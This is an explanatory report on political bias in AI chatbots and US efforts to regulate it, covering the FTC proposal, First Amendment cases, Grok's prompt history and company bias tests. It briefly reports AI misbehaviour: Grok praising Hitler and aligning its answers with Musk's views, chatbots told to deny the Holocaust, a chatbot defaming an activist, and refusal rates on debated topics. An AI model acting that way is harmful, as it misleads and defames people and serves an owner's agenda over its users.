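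Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC would be doing this. To decide whether a chatbot has broken a promise of objectivity, the FTC first has to decide what an objective answer would be. The agency declined a similar task in 2004, when the campaign group MoveOn asked it to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the FTC's chairman at the time, said there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news".

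The draft's examples further weaken the FTC's position. Besides "historical injustices", the draft warns of companies that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Both are causes of the left, which supports the charge of viewpoint discrimination, where government disfavours speech because of the opinion it expresses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners add that a future commission could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate science or vaccines.

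The best defence of the proposal is that the FTC would only hold companies to their own promises, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. This defence works if a court can check the promise. Szóka and colleagues describe an FTC case against the publisher of a book on diabetes, whose advertising said the book's plan had "nothing to do with changing your diet". Part of the plan was entirely about diet, so the judge could find the claim misleading without settling any medical question. An AI company that advertised a system prompt free of political instructions, and then added some, would be open to a similar case. But xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" is a boast that nobody can measure, and the FTC has traditionally not pursued such claims.

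The FTC could also answer that it isn't forcing any company to change its model, because disclosure is enough. Its critics see required disclosure as another constitutional problem. The government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but a company required to say its chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be making a controversial statement that it probably doesn't believe. The ACLU (2026) objects that the standard for adequate disclosure is so open-ended that the FTC would still have wide discretion to police companies' editorial choices.

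A narrower rule might survive a First Amendment challenge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners suggest that government could perhaps require companies to publish their system prompts. Because the text already exists, nobody would have to profess a belief. In a 2026 study, 89% of participants supported at least some openness about these prompts. Such a rule seems the most defensible form of the FTC's idea, though it would reveal only the steering a company does through the prompt, not a slant from pretraining or from raters' preferences.

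### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

*Moody* helps AI companies only if the law treats a chatbot's answers like a social media feed, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether it does. Szóka and colleagues regard the answers as the developer's own speech. The ACLU considers it expression when a model writes satire or follows a company's rules about extremist content, but conduct, which government can regulate, when a model screens job applicants or steers a car. On this view, Colorado's law against discrimination by automated systems restricts conduct, and the FTC is wrong to treat it as a restriction on truthful speech.

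Lower courts have not settled the matter either. The ACLU cites rulings from Hawaii and California that protect AI-generated political speech, but those cases involved people using AI to express themselves, which is easier to defend than what a chatbot writes by itself. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the decisions to an AI tool.

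A company's claim to First Amendment protection is therefore strongest when its staff wrote a rule that shaped the answer, and weakest when the slant came from training data without anyone choosing it. But an accidental slant also falls outside the FTC's theory, which applies only if the company steered its model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners point out that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, whatever its source, so a federal standard for chatbots' answers could be unconstitutional even if the chatbot's maker had no speech rights in them.

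### Letters and investigations

Officials can also pressure companies without making a new rule. In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies asking for their communications with the Biden administration about AI censorship. He presented the request as a way to expose government pressure, but the letter also put pressure on the companies because his committee can issue subpoenas.

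That July, Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer-protection law. The FTC would make a similar argument a year later. This was a poor example, because a ranking of presidents is an opinion and Microsoft's chatbot had refused to rank them.

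Lawyers call this kind of informal pressure jawboning. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of pressuring insurers to stop doing business with it. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead, explaining that officials may criticise and persuade but may not threaten to use their powers to suppress speech. A senator may therefore complain about ChatGPT on television, but an attorney general who demands internal records and hints at prosecution because a chatbot insulted the president comes much closer to making a prohibited threat. The FTC's statement could have a similar effect without a lawsuit if companies quietly changed their models to stay out of trouble.

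Democratic wins in the November 2026 elections mostly affect what Congress does. In any chamber they control from January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees and decide what to investigate, perhaps including the FTC's proposal. But state attorneys general don't answer to Congress. The executive order, the memo and the FTC's plan don't depend on it either, and Trump could veto a bill to block them.

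### Who decides what is neutral?

AI ethics scholars and Democrats raise a more basic objection, which applies even to government purchasing. If "neutral" has no agreed meaning, whatever the government chooses becomes the standard. Officials have no untouched version of a model to restore, because a base model is not much use until developers decide how it should behave. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) raises the same objection to the FTC's idea of accuracy.

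The executive order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Scholars have published a great deal of research on both, some of it contested. If a chatbot summarises that research fairly, officials might disagree about whether the answer is truth-seeking or dogma.

The best reply to this objection is that people can see that some answers are more one-sided than others without a perfect definition of neutrality. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that Republicans and Democrats often see the same slant in an answer, and that telling a model to be neutral reduces the slant they see. An agency could ask for something similarly modest, such as giving the main arguments on each side and not volunteering an opinion. Someone still has to decide which arguments are the main ones, but a school district makes the same kind of decision when it buys a history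 textbook.

That is a good answer for a buyer, who has to choose some standard. But it doesn't help a regulator, because *Moody* bars the government from rebalancing private speech even if the imbalance is real.

### The comparison with China

Some critics compare the US approach with China's. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that might undermine the state. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, they test their models on banks of questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of those it is not supposed to answer. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, drew the comparison when Trump signed his order, though he called the American method softer because it works through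 federal contracts. The difference is larger than that suggests, because an American company can ignore the order, give up federal sales and still offer the public any chatbot it likes. It can also take the government to court and win, as Anthropic did in August. The FTC's proposal is closer to China's approach, since it would cover chatbots sold to everyone, but a company could keep its model's political slant if it disclosed it, and an independent judge would decide whether the FTC was right.

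## Does competition give users a real choice of viewpoints?

Libertarians argue that users can switch away from a slanted chatbot but can't opt out of a slanted regulator's rules. This argument doesn't depend on chatbots being neutral. The libertarian Cato Institute and the free-market R Street Institute both made it to the FTC in the summer of 2026.

### The libertarian case

Inserra, Huddleston and Londono (2026) argue in a *Public Comment* for Cato that the FTC has no workable way to decide when a chatbot is too biased. Officials would have to question each chatbot on every contentious issue and then tell deliberate distortion from ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot consistently favoured one view but gave strong evidence for it, officials would have to decide whether that was bias or accuracy.

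Like the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cato worries about how a future FTC might use this power, for example to penalise a company whose chatbot emphasises biology in answers about sex and gender. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, say that future administrations would "undoubtedly" use the power to police speech. The R Street Institute's *Trump's woke AI efforts should focus on the real problem* had made a similar point about the president's executive order, saying that neutrality is a worthy goal but that its official definition would change with each administration.

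Both filings compare chatbots with products that government leaves alone. Many readers doubt that the New York Times lives up to "all the news that's fit to print", but the FTC doesn't check. Video games can carry political values without a warning label, and players learn about those values from reviews. Purnell and Thierer argue that published bias tests, such as the Washington Post's, serve a similar purpose for chatbot users. The newspaper comparison is imperfect, though, because a newspaper's critics can all examine the same article, while a chatbot writes each answer for one person.

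The Cato Institute also argues in its filing that policing accuracy could discourage improvements. After the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, Anthropic rereleased it with filters that send some dangerous questions to a weaker model. Under the FTC's theory, that could count as secretly steering users away from the best answer. Cato would rather have the FTC teach people how to judge what AI tells them, just as it already educates them about fraud.

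Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, argues that switching chatbots is easier than switching social networks. People stay on a social network they dislike because their friends or followers are there, but chatbots have no such network effect, so an unhappy user is "mere clicks away" from another product. He expects more alternatives to appear as the big chatbots become more biased or restrictive.

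### Why users might not switch

Some conservatives also distrust the market. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* argues that a few companies control the best models, the largest datasets and the computing power needed to compete, and can use them to sway public opinion. The Civitas Institute compares this with the years when Ford, General Motors and Chrysler dominated the American car market and their cars looked alike. But Civitas proposes more competition as the remedy, so its position is closer to Cato's than to the FTC's.

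Rival chatbots could also lean the same way because they learned from similar material. The Decoder suggests that Grok still leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their answers. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*, Rozado has similarly proposed that companies may have fine-tuned their models on text written by ChatGPT, and that the models picked up its political lean. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain why companies with very different owners sell chatbots with similar politics.

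A slant is also hard to notice. Readers in experiments often spot one, but only after researchers ask them to look for it. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the minimum wage gets a single answer, with nothing to compare it to. Published tests help less than R Street suggests, because their results conflict. In one test, Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major chatbots, but in others it was the furthest right.

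Inserra's point about network effects still holds, and leaving ChatGPT is easier than leaving Facebook. But switching has become somewhat harder since he wrote, because chatbots now save information about their users, and someone who switches has to start again without it.

### Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI offers the best test of the libertarian case because it set out to sell a chatbot, Grok, that differed from the others. Musk has complained for years that other chatbots are "woke", and xAI describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking".

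The New York Times recreated older versions of Grok from the system prompts xAI had used at different times, then asked each version 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. In June 2025, a user complained after Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By July 6, the system prompt included an instruction to be politically incorrect, and in the Times's test this version linked the left to more violent incidents.

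Two days later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day. The company apologised and blamed outdated instructions for making Grok copy the tone of extremist posts on X, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. That may explain the antisemitism, but xAI did want Grok to be politically incorrect, since it brought back a prompt allowing this on July 15.

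By July 11, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Some answers flipped within days. For example, Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on July 8 to two on July 11.

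According to Willison (2025), xAI admitted that when people asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for what the company or its owner, Musk, had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI changed the prompts and, to its credit, published them, so outsiders can see what it is telling Grok to do.

Much of Grok's political difference seems to come from those prompts. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without them, and that version's answers were about as neutral as ChatGPT's or Gemini's.

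Later studies disagree about Grok's political leaning. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play scenarios from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and its scores varied nearly four times as much as most other models'. The other seven models scored between 19 and 39. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence mixed because some studies place Grok with the left-leaning majority and others find that it is the only right-leaning model.

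A chatbot whose average bias is near zero can still give many one-sided answers. In the Post's test, Grok often gave only one side's arguments, sometimes the left's and sometimes the right's. In *Testing AI Chatbots for Political Bias*, a post on the conservative blog HotAir, Sexton (2026) counts Grok as one of the two chatbots that came close to balance. That is fair as an average over many questions, but a user who asks only one question will often see only one side's arguments.

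The difference is clearer in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 politicians with Wikipedia's in November 2026. On average, Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans were further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats showed no shift in either direction. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so people who never chose Musk's version of politics may be getting some of it through another chatbot.

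### Chatbots made for conservatives

A few companies openly sell right-leaning AI. Brookings mentions Gab AI and Truth Search, both from conservative social media companies. An unregulated market can also produce extreme products. Wired reported in 2024 that Gab had instructed some of its chatbots to deny the Holocaust.

Even so, a conservative brand does not guarantee conservative answers. A Washington Post test that included Gab's chatbot Arya found that even models marketed as conservative cited left-leaning arguments more often on average (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Musk has blamed the training text for Grok's lean. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he complained that the internet has a mountain of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller mountain of right-wing nonsense,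 because "the right doesn't write very much!"

A company can make a right-leaning chatbot cheaply. Rozado said that fine-tuning his experimental RightWingGPT in early 2023 cost under $300. The expensive part is the underlying model, which has to be good at everything else people want from a chatbot. A small company can add a slant to someone else's model, but it will struggle to build a better one.

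Usage figures suggest that few people choose a chatbot for its politics. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, although several tests have rated ChatGPT among the more left-leaning chatbots. In January 2026 xAI claimed about 600 million monthly users, but that figure combined Grok with the social network X, so it is a poor measure of demand for Grok. Neither company breaks its users down by party. People do choose by ideology when politics is the main difference between chatbots, as in the experiment with openly slanted ones. Outside the laboratory, they also need a chatbot for homework, code and emails.

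A libertarian could plausibly argue that people who have noticed ChatGPT's slant and keep using it must not mind its politics much. But continued use is not evidence of consent from people who haven't noticed the slant.

If people did sort themselves by party, chatbots with different politics could make polarisation worse, the Manhattan Institute report warns.

### Even-handedness at the large companies

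Unlike xAI and Gab, the biggest companies now promise to serve both sides with one product, and they have published tests to support that claim.

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which tells ChatGPT to be objective by default. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes a test of about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from a loaded left-wing version to a loaded right-wing one. One of its GPT-5 models then looked for five kinds of bias in the answers:

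- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- stating political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Loaded left-wing questions reduced the models' objectivity more than loaded right-wing ones did.

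OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any political bias. That estimate includes answers about recipes, code and other nonpolitical subjects, which make up most of the total. A chatbot that gives a billion answers a day could stay below 0.01% and still give nearly 100,000 biased ones. The share of political answers that are biased would be more useful, but OpenAI's post does not give it.

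Anthropic's test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), instead used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each model had helped both sides equally well. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

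| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Both companies used their own models to grade their own models. Anthropic did more to address this conflict of interest. It ranked two competitors' models above Claude, published its questions and grading instructions, and had GPT-5 grade a sample of the responses, where its grades agreed with Claude's 92% of the time. But the set-up favoured Claude, which ran with a system prompt that Anthropic had recently updated to encourage even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. The test also mostly measures whether a chatbot helps both sides equally, so a chatbot could do well by writing excellent essays for both parties and still lean left when a user asks what should be done about housing.

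Llama 4 scored low even though Meta had presented it in April 2025 as a correction of the industry's left-wing lean. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for its predecessor, and gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok. In Anthropic's test, it refused 9% of requests, the most of any model. The choice of grader also affects Llama 4's score. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that hadn't done what the user asked.

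### Customers, lawsuits or politicians?

The dates give some idea of what pushed the companies, though they can't prove motives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic begins training Claude on traits related to even-handedness |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's first Model Spec asks for an objective point of view |
| January 2025 | President Trump returns to office |
| February 2025 | OpenAI expands the Model Spec's section on truth-seeking; Anthropic starts reporting bias results for new models |
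| April 5, 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 |
| April 29, 2025 | Robby Starbuck sues Meta |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the order on "woke AI" |
| August 2025 | Meta settles with Starbuck |
| October 9, 2025 | OpenAI publishes its bias test |
| October 14, 2025 | David Sacks attacks Anthropic |
| November 13, 2025 | Anthropic publishes its bias test |

OpenAI and Anthropic were working on even-handedness before Trump returned to office, so his order can't have started that work. Both say they want users across the political spectrum to trust their products, which also makes commercial sense. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the spectrum.

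Politics explains the publicity better. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it a week later, partly by citing the Manhattan Institute's finding that Claude was less biased than most rivals. Anthropic published its detailed test within a month. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that the test came out a week before the deadline for the government's guidance on buying unbiased AI. Fortune (2025) also linked it to the administration's campaign.

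The lawsuit probably had less influence. Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued for defamation because Meta's chatbot had falsely said he took part in the January 6 riot at the Capitol. Under the settlement, he became an adviser to Meta on political bias. But Meta had announced its plan to reduce bias more than three weeks before he sued. The timing fits a political explanation better, since Meta had also announced in January, shortly before Trump took office, that it would end its US fact-checking programme.

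Google's 2024 withdrawal of Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people is still the best example of public anger changing a product without a regulator's help. But users could see at a glance that a picture of a Black Nazi soldier was wrong. A mild slant in an answer about taxes is harder to notice, so it is unlikely to cause the same outcry.

### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers in pluralistic alignment think a single chatbot could serve people who disagree, so that nobody has to switch to another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. Suppose someone asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty.

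- An Overton-pluralistic chatbot gives the range of reasonable views in one answer. It would cover justice for victims, deterrence, wrongful convictions and the morality of state killing. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- A steerable chatbot answers from whatever perspective the user chooses. A user could ask for the Catholic Church's view and get a case for abolition, or ask for a conservative prosecutor's view and get a case for keeping executions.
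- A distributional chatbot varies its answers to match a population. If 55% of Americans supported the death penalty, it would defend it in about 55 of every 100 separate conversations.

The distributional form is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it is an odd way to give advice, because each user sees only one answer and can't tell that the next person got the opposite.

Current chatbots do best at steering. Anthropic's paired requests come close to testing this, and four of the six models scored 94% or higher. How well chatbots do on the Overton form depends on how strict the test is. Gemini almost always gave both sides when the Post questioned it, but most issues have more than two. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,209 Americans judge eight models' answers to 60 questions, and measured what share of the different viewpoints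 each answer represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. On the distributional form, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), by Sorensen and colleagues, reported that ordinary post-training can make models worse at matching the spread of human answers.

All three forms require someone to decide which views count as reasonable, which perspectives a user may choose, or which population the chatbot should match. At the moment, the companies decide. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints", and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Few people would object to leaving out Holocaust denial, but it is harder to decide whether to include less extreme views.

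Polls could set the limits instead, but they would tie a chatbot to current public opinion. A rule that included only views held by at least 30% of the public would have excluded support for same-sex marriage in 1996, when Gallup put it at 27%. The public could also help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to do this for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result, but the organisers still decided whom to invite and which suggestions to reject.
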